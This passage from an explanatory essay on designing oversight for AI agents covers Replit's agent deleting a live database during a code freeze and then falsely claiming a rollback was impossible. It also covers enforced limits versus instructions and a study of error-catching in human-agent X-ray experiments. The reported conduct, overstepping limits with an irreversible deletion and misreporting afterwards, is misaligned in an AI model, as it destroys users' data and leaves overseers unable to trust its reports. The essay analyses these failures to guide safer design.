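Most of these details come from Lemkin and from the agent's messages in his screenshots. The deletion itself is better supported, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it against his company's interest. In a post quoted by NDTV, he wrote that the agent had deleted data from the live database while working in development, and called this "unacceptable".

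The agent's own account of the cause deserves much less weight. Only after Lemkin asked what had happened did it write that it had "panicked" when the database looked empty, and that may not be the real cause. Such accounts can mislead badly. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement about the rollback, he might have given up recoverable data. He told Fortune that he would now challenge what the agent said about the deletion.

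The manager should therefore be able to see her backups on a screen that the clean-up agent doesn't control. She can then check for herself whether she can recover a lost record.

### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction is text that the agent is supposed to follow. An enforced limit is a restriction in the software around the agent that applies even if the agent ignores its instructions. A designer can tell them apart by asking what would happen if the agent ignored the rule. When Lemkin's agent ignored the freeze, nothing else prevented the deletion.

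Replit's design made this possible. SaaStr reports that Replit's apps had used one database for both testing and live customer data, so an agent meant to work only on the app could also reach real records. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate test data from live data. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database and the published app normally uses a different one, so the same command would now destroy test data.

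Masad also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss, so users don't have to rely on it to follow an instruction not to change anything.

Even an agent that nearly always follows instructions can be risky over a long period. Suppose it obeys a rule 99.9% of the time and has 1,000 independent opportunities to break it. The chance that it breaks the rule at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

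That may be acceptable for a rule about phone formats, but not for one that protects the only copy of a database.

Enforced limits have a different weakness, because a program can enforce only what it can test. The manager could turn three of her rules into limits, but each would be broader or narrower than she wants.

| What she wants | Instruction | Enforced limit | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
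| Keep every customer | "Never delete a customer" | A database login that can't delete records | The agent could still overwrite every field |
| No changes while invoices go out | "Change nothing until Monday" | Read-only access until Monday | The agent can't correct an urgent error either |
| Keep branches separate if they pay separately | "Don't merge branches that pay separately" | A program that blocks merges of accounts with different payment terms | Two branches may pay separately on the same terms |

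She needs both the program and the instruction for the last rule. The program stops the cases it can recognise, and the instruction covers those that depend on knowledge missing from the database.

The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode falls between the two. The agent can't decide to skip it, but the check relies on another model's judgement, which is sometimes wrong. Separate databases don't depend on anyone's judgement, but they protect against a narrower danger. If the agent puts a faulty command into the app and the user publishes it, the app can still damage real records, so publishing is a sensible place for a checkpoint.

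The distinction between enforced limits and instructions applies to people too. Uber's software prevented operators from starting the self-driving system outside the routes it had mapped, and the system disengaged if someone unfastened a seat belt. The ban on phones was only an instruction, and supervisors rarely checked that operators followed it, even though Uber relied mainly on the operator's attention for protection in an emergency.

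### Why two failures don't give a failure rate

Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. If every trip carried the same risk, one death in 50,000 trips would give a 95% interval from about one death in 9,000 trips to one in 2 million. This range probably overstates the route's danger, since the calculation uses this route only because someone died there. The calculation also combines trips made with different software and with either one or two people in the car.

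Calculating a failure rate for Replit would require the number of sessions in which an agent could reach live data and the number in which it damaged some. The published accounts don't give even the first number. Lemkin had a large audience and posted about his project every few days, but someone with fewer followers might have restored a backup and told nobody.

Uber's earlier record would have given little warning of the death in Tempe. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two, a bent post in one and a parked car in the other. However rare such crashes are, Tempe shows that an attentive operator will not always be there as a last safeguard.

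### X-ray experiments in which people and agents corrected each other

Other teams catch mistakes before they do much harm. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments at a US facility that produces intense X-rays. Over more than 50 hours, one scientist and a group of agents mapped thin films of tiny crystals. The agents used earlier measurements to choose each new one, and the scientist changed the aims along the way.

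A lead agent turned the scientist's requests into tasks. Specialist agents ran the instrument, analysed the images, planned the measurements and displayed the results. All the agents ran on Claude Code. Afterwards, the researchers used AI models to search all the messages for corrected errors and to identify who had introduced each one and who had caught it first.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
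|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrected errors** | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Introduced by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Introduced by the lead agent | 53 | 73 | 64 |
| Introduced by specialist agents | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Origin not in the messages | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Caught by the scientist | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Caught by the lead agent | 41 | 66 | 69 |
| Caught by specialist agents | 29 | 82 | 48 |

The agents introduced most of the errors and caught most of them. They had far more opportunities to do both because the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text. Between 32% and 41% of the corrections only corrected a mistaken statement, without changing code or settings.

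The scientist caught 19% of the agents' corrected errors in the first experiment, 9% in the second and 21% in the third. These figures leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the scientist's true catch rates could be lower. For example, if the agents made another 100 errors in the third experiment that no one found, the true rate there was about 12%.

The low figure for the second experiment may have more to do with the agents than with the scientist. The lead agent could keep much less text in its working memory than in the other experiments, and the software had to condense its earlier conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others. The lead agent then made many incorrect statements about the specialists' programs. The specialists, who were best placed to notice, caught 43 of its 73 errors.

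The scientist and the agents tended to find different kinds of error. The agents discovered that the scientist had named the wrong data folder and given a value off by a factor of ten. The scientist more often noticed that a result made no physical sense. For example, the scientist had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw on the live map that the points were still 0.05 mm apart. A specialist then found that the program wasn't applying the setting and corrected it.

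The lead agent had checked the setting's value, but the scientist could see what the instrument did because the team included an agent that continuously displayed the measurements as pictures. The scientist therefore didn't have to rely on the other agents' reports, unlike someone reading a summary or a green tick in a trace. The experiments had no comparison group without the live display, so they can't show how many errors it helped to catch.

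The scientist also kept a good deal of authority. The scientist made between 31% and 38% of all decisions, and just over half of those in which one team member decided on another's proposal. The scientist could therefore leave most routine choices to the agents and still settle many of the questions that came up between them.

Besides the instructions, fixed limits on the motors protected the equipment from unsafe movements, and the scientist could cut the agents off from the instrument at any time by closing a single program. The agent that ran the instrument also asked for permission even to make a small change to a sample's name.

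The counts are approximate. Two models from another company checked the reconstructed history of each correction, and one accepted 84% of the histories in full and the other 79%. A human reviewer accepted 18 of 21. Luthra and colleagues note that their results come from one scientist, one instrument and one kind of agent. They had built the system themselves, and a scientist who knew it less well might have caught fewer errors.

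The manager could use the same kind of display. Suppose she has told the clean-up agent to leave freight companies alone, and it has confirmed the rule. A chart of the number of accounts in each industry, drawn directly from the database, should show a flat line for freight. If the line drops overnight, she knows the rule isn't working, even if the agent reports that it is.
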